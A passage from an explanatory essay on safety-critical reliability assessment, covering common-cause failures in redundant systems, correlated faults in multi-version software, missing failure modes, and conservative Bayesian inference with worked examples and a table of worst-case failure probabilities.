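Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and needs only one, and each pump fails on one demand in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000. But suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance error. Both pumps then fail from this shared cause on 5 demands in 10,000. Each pump also fails for its own reasons on 95 demands in 10,000, so separate failures coincide on about 0.9 in 10,000. In total, both pumps fail on about 5.9 demands in 10,000, six times the figure for independent pumps, and the shared cause accounts for 85% of these double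 failures.

If the pumps failed independently, adding a third identical pump would reduce the probability that all of them fail to one in a million. The actual probability would fall only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000, because the shared cause disables all three.

Engineers address this problem by keeping redundant equipment apart, using different designs and estimating from records the fraction of failures that are shared. These measures help a great deal when shared failures are common enough to appear in the records, but when such failures are rare, the fraction is as hard to measure as the failure rate of the whole system.

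Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would then have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers would probably conclude that the versions were independent. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

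Separate teams make related mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version suggests that the input is hard and that other versions may fail on it too. They accept that using different designs improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

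Missing failure modes are harder to quantify, because analysts cannot assign a probability to a mode they have not identified. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the probability that the list of modes is complete, and assuming that the system always fails if it is not. Suppose an analyst calculates a failure probability of one in a million from the listed modes, and is 99.9% sure that nothing important is missing. The cautious estimate is then about one in 1,000, almost all of which comes from the 0.1% chance that the list is incomplete.

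Even if an unlisted failure mode caused a failure only once in 100 demands, a 1-in-1,000 chance that such a mode exists would add one failure in 100,000 demands, ten times the calculated figure of one in a million. A small chance that the list is incomplete can therefore matter more than careful estimates for the failure modes on it. That chance may not be small, since the car mechanics described earlier overlooked about half of the failures that the researchers had removed from their fault tree.

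*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments made before operation that were badly wrong. In his talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that the expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong", and that he was not talking about human wickedness; honest and thorough analysts can leave things out too.

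### Evidence from the same specialists

The same small group of specialists often builds a simulation, chooses the tests that check it and judges how large its error is. If the group does not know about a physical effect, the simulation, the tests and the error estimate will all leave it out. Agreement between the simulation, the tests and the experts can therefore make an assessment look stronger than it is.

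Confidence in a design can depend heavily on whether its simulation and test miss the same flaws. Suppose that engineers give a design a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, that the simulation and the test would each miss the flaw one time in ten, and that a sound design always passes both. If the two checks miss flaws independently, a design that passes both has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If the same people overlooked the same effect in both, so that the test misses exactly the flaws that the simulation missed, the chance is about 1.1%, the same as after the simulation alone.

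Safety specialists call this the problem of multi-legged arguments, in which each "leg" is a separate line of evidence for the same claim. Bishop and colleagues note that a 1996 British defence standard recommended two different legs but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second adds. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the interaction between the legs as subtle and still a subject for research.

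The practical remedy is to have different people check the work. British nuclear regulators require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software and how it was produced, and they require an independent assessment of the test programme. Independent teams, like the review teams at the weapons laboratories, help less when they work from the same measurements as the original group.

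Evidence of a different kind can break the dependence more effectively. The tests at Sizewell B exposed the protection software to realistic demands, regardless of what its designers had assumed. Engineers of a rarely tested system have to look for the closest substitute, such as blind predictions of experiments chosen by someone outside the group.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Specifying a complete prior forces an expert to state more than they know. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. Of all the priors consistent with that belief, the analyst uses the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate of reliability.

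The method grew out of an informal habit in safety assessment. An engineer would gather enough evidence to be highly confident in a strong claim, then make a claim ten or a hundred times weaker and treat it as certain. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out what this reasoning can justify, and Bishop and colleagues added the effect of tests.

Let $y$ be the claimed limit on the failure probability and $x$ the doubt about it, here 0.001 and 0.01. The worst prior consistent with the belief puts the confident 99% exactly at the limit. It puts the doubtful 1% at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

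$$(1-x)\,y + x\cdot 1 = 0.99\times 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011$$

An engineer who is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000 can guarantee only that it is at most about 1 in 90. Almost all of that figure comes from the 1% chance that the engineer is wrong, since the worst case is then certain failure. Even if the engineer were 99% sure of a limit of 1 in a billion, the guarantee would still be only about 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, the engineer would need to be 99.91% sure of a limit of 1 in 10,000.

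Successful tests change this quickly. A system that was certain to fail would have failed the first test, so the doubtful 1% can no longer sit there. After $n$ tests without a failure, the worst case places it at some lower failure probability $z$, and the chance of failure on the next demand is

$$\frac{(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)^n + x\,z\,(1-z)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x(1-z)^n}$$

The analyst chooses the $z$ that makes this as large as possible. If $z$ is high, the successful tests make it implausible. If it is close to $y$, it does little harm. For 100 tests, the worst value is about 0.011, and the answer is 0.00104. The table shows the worst case for the same limit of 0.001 and two levels of confidence:

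| Tests without a failure | 90% confident beforehand | 99% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.00104 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |

After 100 tests, it hardly matters whether the expert was 90% or 99% confident. This is useful, because experts often misjudge their own confidence.

The result depends on several assumptions:

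- The tests present the system with the same mixture of conditions as real use.
- Each test is independent of the others.
- Somebody notices every failure.
- The stated belief is right.

The result depends mostly on the expert's belief. Alone, 100 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3%. The expert's belief accounts for the rest of the reduction to about 0.1%. If the true figure were 0.5%, the system would still have a 61% chance of passing all 100 tests, and the "worst case" would be almost five times too low. The method assumes the worst about anything the expert did not specify, but it does not protect against an error in the belief the expert stated.

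The worst case also never falls below the claimed limit, however many tests succeed, because the method places all the expert's belief in the claim exactly at that limit. Most engineers would find this too strict after a million successes. Bishop and colleagues suggest asking the expert for the probability that the system has no faults. In one example, an expert is 99% confident of a limit of 0.0005 and gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults. After 1,000 successful tests, the worst case is 0.00019.

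Bishop and colleagues think experts can judge the chance that a system is perfect more comfortably than the chance that its failure probability is tiny. A very simple design with a checked proof of correctness might be perfect. This approach suits design faults, but a physical part that wears out cannot have a failure probability of zero.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to any number of partial beliefs and to tests that include failures. Their results show that assuming less about the prior can require many more tests. An engineer with a flat prior needs 4,602 successful demands to reach a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million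 and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the worst prior that fits these probabilities, the engineer needs 46,861 successes. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 demands with the flat prior and 52,320 with the worst one.

Sometimes no amount of testing is enough to meet the target. If the second dividing line in that example were above about 0.0002 instead of at 0.0001, a single failure would make the 99% target unreachable, however many successes followed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this caution is not excessive, because the engineer has stated no belief that rules out the bad outcome.

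They also warn that the prior that gives the worst case for one question may not give the worst case for another, so an engineer cannot use the figure of 0.00104 for one demand to calculate the chance of surviving the next thousand. Small departures from independence between tests can also change the results significantly. For extremely reliable systems, the conclusions depend so heavily on the partial beliefs that the problem Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993 arises again.

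### Evidence from earlier versions

The most common source of a strong prior is an earlier version of the same product. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, list phrases such as "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent" that appear in the licensing of many critical systems. These arguments apply evidence from one system or setting to another, so they depend on how similar the two are. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software, and engineers have none for warhead designs either.

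Betschinske and colleagues explain why this is a serious problem for automated driving. Carmakers change the software often, and even a small change in its structure or function can alter the vehicle's behaviour considerably, so the distance driven by earlier vehicles may no longer represent how the new one behaves. The problem is milder in mechanical systems, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that strengthening one part of a structure can redirect the strain to another part that was not designed for it.

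Carmakers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying recordings from earlier vehicles through the new software. For automatic emergency braking, this could show how often a false prediction of a collision leads the new software to brake. Engineers would still have to show that the old recordings produce the same mixture of false predictions as driving the new vehicle does. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce test driving and found that all had substantial gaps or other weaknesses and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

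Conservative Bayesian inference can show how much a design change weakens a reliability claim. Suppose that the old version fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and that engineers are 95% confident that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its worst-case probability of failure on a demand is about 0.051, some fifty times the old limit. After 100 successful tests, it is 0.0012. Without the old record, the engineers would need thousands of new tests to make a similar claim. But the record's value depends on the 95% confidence, which is a judgement about the design change that engineers cannot check against the old record.
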